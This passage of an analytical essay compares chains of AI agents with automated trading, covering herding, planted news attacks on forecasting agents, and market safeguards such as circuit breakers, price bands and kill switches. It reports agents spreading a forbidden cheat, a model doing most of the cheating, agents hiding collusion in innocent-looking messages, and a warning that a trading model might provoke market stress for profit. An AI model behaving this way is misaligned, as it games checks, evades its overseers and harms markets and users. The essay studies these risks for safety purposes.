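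Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that such risks depend on the domain, and that the structure behind a financial collapse "probably will not occur in any other domain." That is a reason for caution about the comparison with automated trading. Their scenario of herding by trading agents is set in an electricity grid, but the agents trade energy, so it is still a market. Yet a forbidden practice also spread through some of Vaid's networks, which had no prices or trades. This supports a limited version of the comparison, in which bad behaviour can spread between agents without a market, though not necessarily in the same way.

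### Whether a price helps or harms

The main objection to the comparison is that most chains of AI agents lack a market price, which lets traders profit from correcting mistakes. These chains might therefore be more fragile than markets, in which case the history of automated trading would understate the danger.

A defender of the comparison can accept this and treat markets as a favourable case. If programs cause crashes even in markets, where other traders earn money by stopping them, designers of agent chains have more reason to study those crashes.

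But a price also carries the error to every trader at once, as it did in May 2010. A cheat in Vaid's networks reached six neighbours per round, and agents had to read the code to copy it. Without a price, a mistake may therefore last longer but reach fewer agents. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many agents read the same channel.

Some agent chains can use tests as a substitute for the market price. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, that errors in software surface quickly because programs can test the output. In law or long-range planning, such tests mostly don't exist. A test can also be wrong and reward the error, as happened in Vaid's experiments. A warning from another agent, which was free to send and earned no reward, worked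 best as a correction there, but only if it arrived before the system accepted the cheat.

### Stopping a chain and reconstructing it

Reid and colleagues divide agent systems into three tiers according to who governs them. In the first, one organisation controls every agent; in the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules; in the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. An exchange resembles the second tier, since rival firms trade there under common rules. Lessons about halting a market should therefore apply best to company platforms with shared rules and least to the open web.

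Those who think the comparison is still useful on the open web can point to what Bankr did in March 2025. It had no authority over Grok, but it broke the link by making its own bot ignore Grok's replies. This is much easier with one reader than with ten thousand, each of which would have to recognise the problem for itself. An agent that recognises the problem also needs a way to act on it. Vaid cites a study of research agents that reported a cheat to the rest of their group but had no tools to stop it spreading.

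Investigators also have better evidence about markets. Regulators can demand trading records and question firms, as they did after the 2010 crash, while the message that started the transfer in May 2026 is gone. But the transfer itself is on a public ledger, so outsiders know more about that payment than about who sold United shares in 2008. Logs of what each agent read would supply the missing evidence, but using the technology doesn't in general oblige anyone to keep them, and whoever caused an accident would often be the one holding them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that agents that collude deliberately can hide their coordination in messages that look harmless, so even complete logs may not expose them.

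### Agents that could ask for confirmation

The best argument that chains of agents will be safer than automated markets is that agents understand what they read. A language model can detect that a report has only one source, look for a second one, or query the sender, whereas a trading program in 2010 had no way to determine why prices were falling.

Zhang and Stadie tested part of this. When they asked models to judge one passage at a time, the models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages but also 46% of the genuine ones. A forecaster that discarded everything it suspected would lose nearly half of its real news. When they told the models that exactly one of five passages was fake, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. The models could evidently tell which passage was most suspicious, but not whether any of them was false.

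They also rarely questioned the invented event without a prompt, doing so in their reasoning for only 4–6% of the attacked forecasts. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor did better, noting in 29% of attacked runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. However, its forecast replaced the ten agents' average only when the supervisor was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. In a test where the system searched the archive normally, the supervisor overruled the agents in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the planted article. In all 11, the supervisor's own extra searches had found the same article.

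These are arguably design flaws in the systems. A rule could require the supervisor to act on its doubts, and Claude Opus 5.5 shows that a model can consistently report a problem when instructed to. But a model that is cautious in one task may not be cautious in another. GPT-5.6 Luna was wary of the false AP and Pentagon reports in Wang and Saxena's tests, yet it did most of the cheating in Vaid's experiments.

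More checking also has drawbacks. Zhang and Stadie combined two defences, filtering out suspicious passages and making separate forecasts from different parts of the archive. Together these stopped attacks with up to four articles, but sixteen slightly altered copies of genuine articles got past them. On days without an attack, the defences changed 29% of the system's decisions and discarded 39% of its genuine news. They also needed 48 calls to a language model instead of one. Making separate forecasts works only for an operator that controls the archive, so agents that search the open web can't use that defence.

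## Trading halts and limits, and whether they would work for agents

Defences that screen what an agent reads take a lot of resources and discard genuine news. Exchanges and their regulators have mostly relied on cruder safeguards, which block orders once a price, an order or a loss passes a fixed limit, whatever the traders have read. Agents outside markets could use some of these safeguards almost unchanged, but others depend on things only an exchange has.

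### Pausing a whole market

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after share prices collapsed in October 1987. Under the rules in force since 2013, they stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they close for the day. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20% limit applies.

A trading halt gives investors time to find out why prices are falling and buyers time to raise money. It works only if every exchange stops at once, since sellers would otherwise move to any that stayed open.

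The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index did not fall 13% on any of them, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and financial firms reviewed the halts in 2021 and concluded that they seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it.

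### Selling early to beat the halt

The prospect of a halt can also make traders sell sooner. Suppose a fund must raise $10 million by evening to pay investors who are leaving. The index is down 6%, and a 7% fall would halt trading for at least 15 minutes, so the fund's manager sells immediately. If many managers do the same, their selling triggers the halt they were trying to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect.

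In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes when the main index had fallen 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, each time falling the last two percentage points within minutes of reopening. The regulator suspended the rule that week. Fear of the second limit probably made sellers hurry, but it can't have been the only cause of the falls, because the index fell by about 5% again on 11 January without a circuit breaker.

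*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives a magnet effect from a model in which investors trade to share risk. In the model, a limit lowers prices and makes them more volatile even before it is reached, which raises the chance of reaching it. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) compares halts in individual shares with similar price moves in the same shares that did not lead to a halt. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230% higher and volatility 50–115% higher. However, exchanges often halt a share because important news is due, so part of the difference may come from the news.

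The design of a halt probably matters a great deal. China left only two percentage points between the pause and the closure, so anyone who hadn't sold before the pause had good reason to sell quickly when trading resumed. The American rule leaves six points. The pause in E-Mini futures in May 2010 lasted only five seconds, so it didn't keep anyone from trading for long, and it is the halt most likely to have stopped a crash.

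### Price bands for single shares

The flash crash did not trigger the market-wide circuit breaker, which at the time required a 10% fall. American exchanges responded with limits on each share. Under the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which they phased in from 2013, nobody may trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band usually extends 5% above and below that average for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. It is wider for very cheap shares and, for many shares, in the last 25 minutes of the day.

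Halden's shares, at $40, would probably have the 10% band, so they could trade only between $36 and $44. If sellers offer shares at $36 and buyers don't clear those offers within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists Halden pauses trading everywhere for at least five minutes and restarts it with an auction. The band also prevents sales at one cent, which happened in 2010. Five minutes may be enough for a company to deny a rumour, but not if its offices are still closed, as Emulex's were.

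The plan relies on the recent price being a good guide to value, which made it weak against the steady market decline that Wang and Saxena simulated.

Pauses in some securities can also disturb others. On 24 August 2015 the exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, most of them funds that hold baskets of shares. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but that morning many couldn't tell what the holdings were worth, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

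### Checks at the broker and the kill switch

Other safeguards apply to individual firms. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, when some brokers were letting customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name with no checks. A broker's systems must now reject orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit, orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, and apparent duplicates. The broker must control these systems itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC enforced this rule against Knight Capital.

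The European Union's RTS 6 regulation has applied since January 2018 to firms that trade with algorithms. Each firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. After a strategy has run a preset number of times, the system must also switch itself off until a member of staff turns it back on.

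The kill function cannot undo completed trades, so the firm keeps whatever it has bought. Both sets of rules also apply mainly to one firm or customer at a time. A broker would have no reason to reject any single order from the agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation, but together those orders crash the price.

### Cancelling trades afterwards

After the flash crash, the exchanges also replaced case-by-case decisions on "clearly erroneous" trades with fixed thresholds. If an error affected only a few stocks, they could cancel trades at least 10% away from a reference price for stocks priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% for more expensive ones. If it affected 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30%. Under the 30% threshold, the exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six of the 154 stocks it had traded by mistake.

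Since 2022 the exchanges have mostly stopped reviewing trades made while a price band applied, because the band should already have blocked the worst prices, so traders can be surer that their purchases will stand. Exchanges can still reverse some trades, but to do so they need a complete record of trades, identifiable parties on both sides and a reference price.

### Equivalents for agents outside markets

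| Market safeguard | Equivalent for agents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | A pause across a whole platform | A central venue, and one number that shows trouble |
| Price band | A limit on reposting one item | An agreed normal level |
| Broker's checks | Spending caps and limits on actions | A regulated firm that every action must pass through |
| Kill function | Access the owner can revoke, and a delay before irreversible acts | A list of actions that the owner can still cancel |
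| Identity behind each order | Provenance records | A general duty to keep them |
| Cancelled trades | Refunds and reversals | A reference price, and often any way to restore what was lost |

Caps are the easiest to copy, because an agent's owner can set them without anyone else's cooperation. Robinhood's agents can spend only the money customers deposit in a separate account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). Robinhood also offers previews of orders before they go through (Robinhood, 2026). But the agent can still read the balances and transactions in all the customer's accounts, as LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out. The cap limits how much the agent can lose but doesn't prevent it from disclosing this information.

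A spending cap also does not prevent harm that involves no spending. The supermarket's agent in the flood example spent no money when it cancelled three days of deliveries. Preventing this would have required a limit on cancellations, much like the limit on repetition in RTS 6.

A kill switch is more useful if the agent has to wait before doing anything irreversible, because the action can still be cancelled during the wait. The false reports described earlier suggest roughly how long the wait should be.

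| False report | Time until a public correction |
|---|---|
| AP tweet | 2 minutes |
| SEC's Bitcoin post | 15 minutes |
| Tariff-pause headline | 22 minutes |
| United, from its arrival on Bloomberg | 23 minutes |
| Emulex | 87 minutes |
| Avon | About 90 minutes |
| Audience | 2 hours 46 minutes |

An agent that checked again after half an hour could have learned of the mistake in four of the seven cases, and after three hours in all seven. No practical delay would have exposed the false gas trades. A trader who waited three hours would lose most of the profit from true news, but a purchasing agent often loses little by ordering a few hours later. Being able to wait is probably the clearest advantage that other agent chains have over markets, though it disappears where waiting is dangerous, as it is after a genuine warning about a security flaw.

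**Limits on reposting.** In the earlier example with a branching ratio of 1.2, each post reached ten agents. If the platform showed each post to only five, the ratio would fall to 0.6 and the average cluster would be 2.5 posts. The limit would also slow the spread of true warnings, and it would slow but not stop a post that fools every agent running on the same model.

**Provenance records** would attach the address and time of the original to every repost. With them, readers of the Reuters alert in April 2025 could have seen that it led back to an anonymous account. They would not have helped with the AP tweet, which came from AP's real account.

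**Platform-wide pauses** are the hardest to copy. A delivery platform could suspend new cancellations whenever they reached ten times the usual rate, but if the cancellations were a response to a real flood, that rule would keep lorries driving towards the water. A fall in share prices may also be either justified or a false alarm, but a five-minute pause in trading rarely endangers anyone. On the open web, no operator could order a pause.

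Published designs for trading agents do not yet include even the simple controls. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that described a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven had released code, and none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. That code cannot place real orders, so commercial products may well be better protected. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked either kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

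### The rule the CFTC abandoned

In November 2015, the CFTC proposed detailed rules for trading programs, called Regulation Automated Trading or Regulation AT. The rules would have made more firms that trade by algorithm register with the agency. These firms would also have had to test their programs, check orders before sending them and keep their source code open to inspection. Trading firms objected most strongly to the last requirement, because officials could have read their most valuable secrets without a subpoena.

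A speech on the CFTC's website made the case for a few more rules, including on algorithmic trading, because the stakes of not acting were so high. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo voted to publish the proposal for comment but doubted that it would improve market safety enough to justify the cost. Giancarlo (2016) preferred standards drafted by industry working groups and adopted by exchanges. In *Address of CFTC Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo to the American Enterprise Institute*, he still listed flawed algorithms, crowded positions and misread data among the risks of automated trading, which he put at up to 70% of regulated futures markets.

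The CFTC revised the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020. That December it adopted three short principles for futures exchanges instead. They require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading, to put all electronic orders through risk controls, and to promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

The principles are cheaper and leave exchanges free to update their controls, but they are hard to apply to agents outside exchanges because they put the duty on a central venue. Regulation AT, which was abandoned, put more of the duty on the firms that ran the programs, and such firms exist wherever there are agents. It would probably be the better starting point for a government that wanted to regulate agents on the open web, though the government would still have to deal with the rule's costs and settle the dispute over source code.

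### The Bank of England's change of tone

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that traders who used the same few models or datasets could end up with similar positions and all sell at once. It added that a highly autonomous model might learn that market stress is profitable and try to cause it. The committee also said that AI could help firms manage risk, and that more customised investments could make investors' portfolios less alike.

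At that point the committee planned mainly to monitor developments, and to consider further measures if AI made trading much more correlated. Rules against market abuse already applied, and senior managers were already personally accountable. In the latest survey available to the committee, 55% of the AI uses that financial firms reported involved some automated decisions, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

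Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed in a letter the committee published in April 2026, according to *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026). Deputy governor Sarah Breeden wrote that the Bank was working with other countries' authorities on how agents might affect trading, and that tests would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs. Separately, the Bank was developing scenarios for AI investment and adoption to inform its stress tests, according to *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* (PYMNTS).

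In the speech *Agents of change* on 30 June, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. Breeden also raised the possibility of writing public policy goals into the agents' objectives, but did not propose any rules. Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were enough.

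The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) said the evidence so far suggested that trading firms used the more autonomous kinds of AI mostly for research, coding support and surveillance of trading, because their outputs are hard to predict and to keep within limits. The Bank thought this could change if such systems began to outperform older models in tests. A key question would then be whether regulators could see what many agents were doing together and intervene. To study this, the Bank is helping to build Project Logos, a simulated market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers.

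The Bank's evidence concerns professional firms. Retail customers who let an agent trade without approval already give it more autonomy than most of those firms do, although with far less money.

### American regulators and an unanswered letter

Seven House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent the SEC 13 questions on 23 June 2026. Foster and Sherman (2026) asked whether the agency had required limits on funding, positions or order sizes, and whether it had studied herding among agents trained on similar data. They also asked whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on hallucinated, outdated or manipulated information, or on social media rumours. They requested answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not seem to have replied publicly. The personal blog elmerdata.ai pointed out that such a letter is a request, not a subpoena.

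In May, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regime (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). He acknowledged that errors in widely used tools "could propagate at an alarming speed", but said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy.

It is less clear who has deployed a retail trading agent, because one company builds it, a customer connects it and a broker carries out its orders. Robinhood's terms treat the agent's decisions as the customer's own. LexBlog notes that such terms don't settle whether the developer or the platform counts as an investment adviser or a broker under securities law. It expects years of litigation unless Congress acts.

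CFTC chairman Michael Selig seems more open to new rules. In a May interview, he said that anybody can now set up an agent and that this amplifies the old risk of algorithms going wrong (Milken Institute, *The Next Era of Innovation*, 2026). The CFTC would expect a person or firm to stand behind any agent that registered with it. Selig wanted "some controls" but also the "minimum effective dose of regulation". On 12 May he said that the agency may introduce AI rules for exchanges and other regulated firms (Corso, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*, 2026). The rules would probably cover trading and financial advice, judging by WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*.

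FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, added a section on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In a follow-up article, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert listed agents that execute trades among the types of agent that member firms were beginning to explore. The risks he described include agents that exceed their authority and chains of reasoning that are hard to audit. The article created no new duties, and it contains a reminder that FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology firms use.

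### The case against new rules

Opponents of new rules can argue that registration, testing and annual certification, which a large trading firm can afford, could be too expensive for a person with one agent and $1,700. Selig argued that regulators cannot force every new software system into a structure designed for financial intermediaries. Early rules may also fit the technology badly. Atkins prefers the precedent of the SEC's treatment of electronic trading systems in the 1990s, when it issued guidance for several years before it wrote a tailored rule. But regulators that wait may act only after an accident. The market-wide circuit breaker followed the crash of 1987, and the price bands followed the crash of 2010.

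Another drawback is false halts, which make up a larger share of all halts when dangerous items are rare. Suppose a platform's agents act on 10,000 items a day, five of which are dangerous fakes. A control that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly stops 1% of the genuine items will stop four or five fakes and about 100 genuine items, so roughly 96% of its halts will be mistakes. That may be acceptable if each halt lasts ten minutes and the control prevents a serious accident, but if a person has to clear each halt, staff may soon approve them without looking.

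The objection that existing duties are enough is strongest for individual trading agents. A broker must still check a retail agent's order under the market access rule, the exchange still applies price bands, and the laws against manipulation still apply. In December 2024, CFTC staff similarly reminded regulated firms that existing requirements cover their use of AI. A new rule that repeated these duties would add paperwork but little safety.

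Those duties do much less about thousands of small orders that are each acceptable. A broker could use its present powers to address part of that problem, for example by slowing agents' orders when unusually many of its customers' agents sell the same thinly traded share. It would not see agents at other brokers, so someone who can see the whole market would have to handle the rest of the problem.

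The argument from existing duties mostly fails outside finance. In the flood example, no equivalent of the market access rule requires the haulage company to check its agent's notices before they go out, or the supermarket to limit how many deliveries its agent can cancel.
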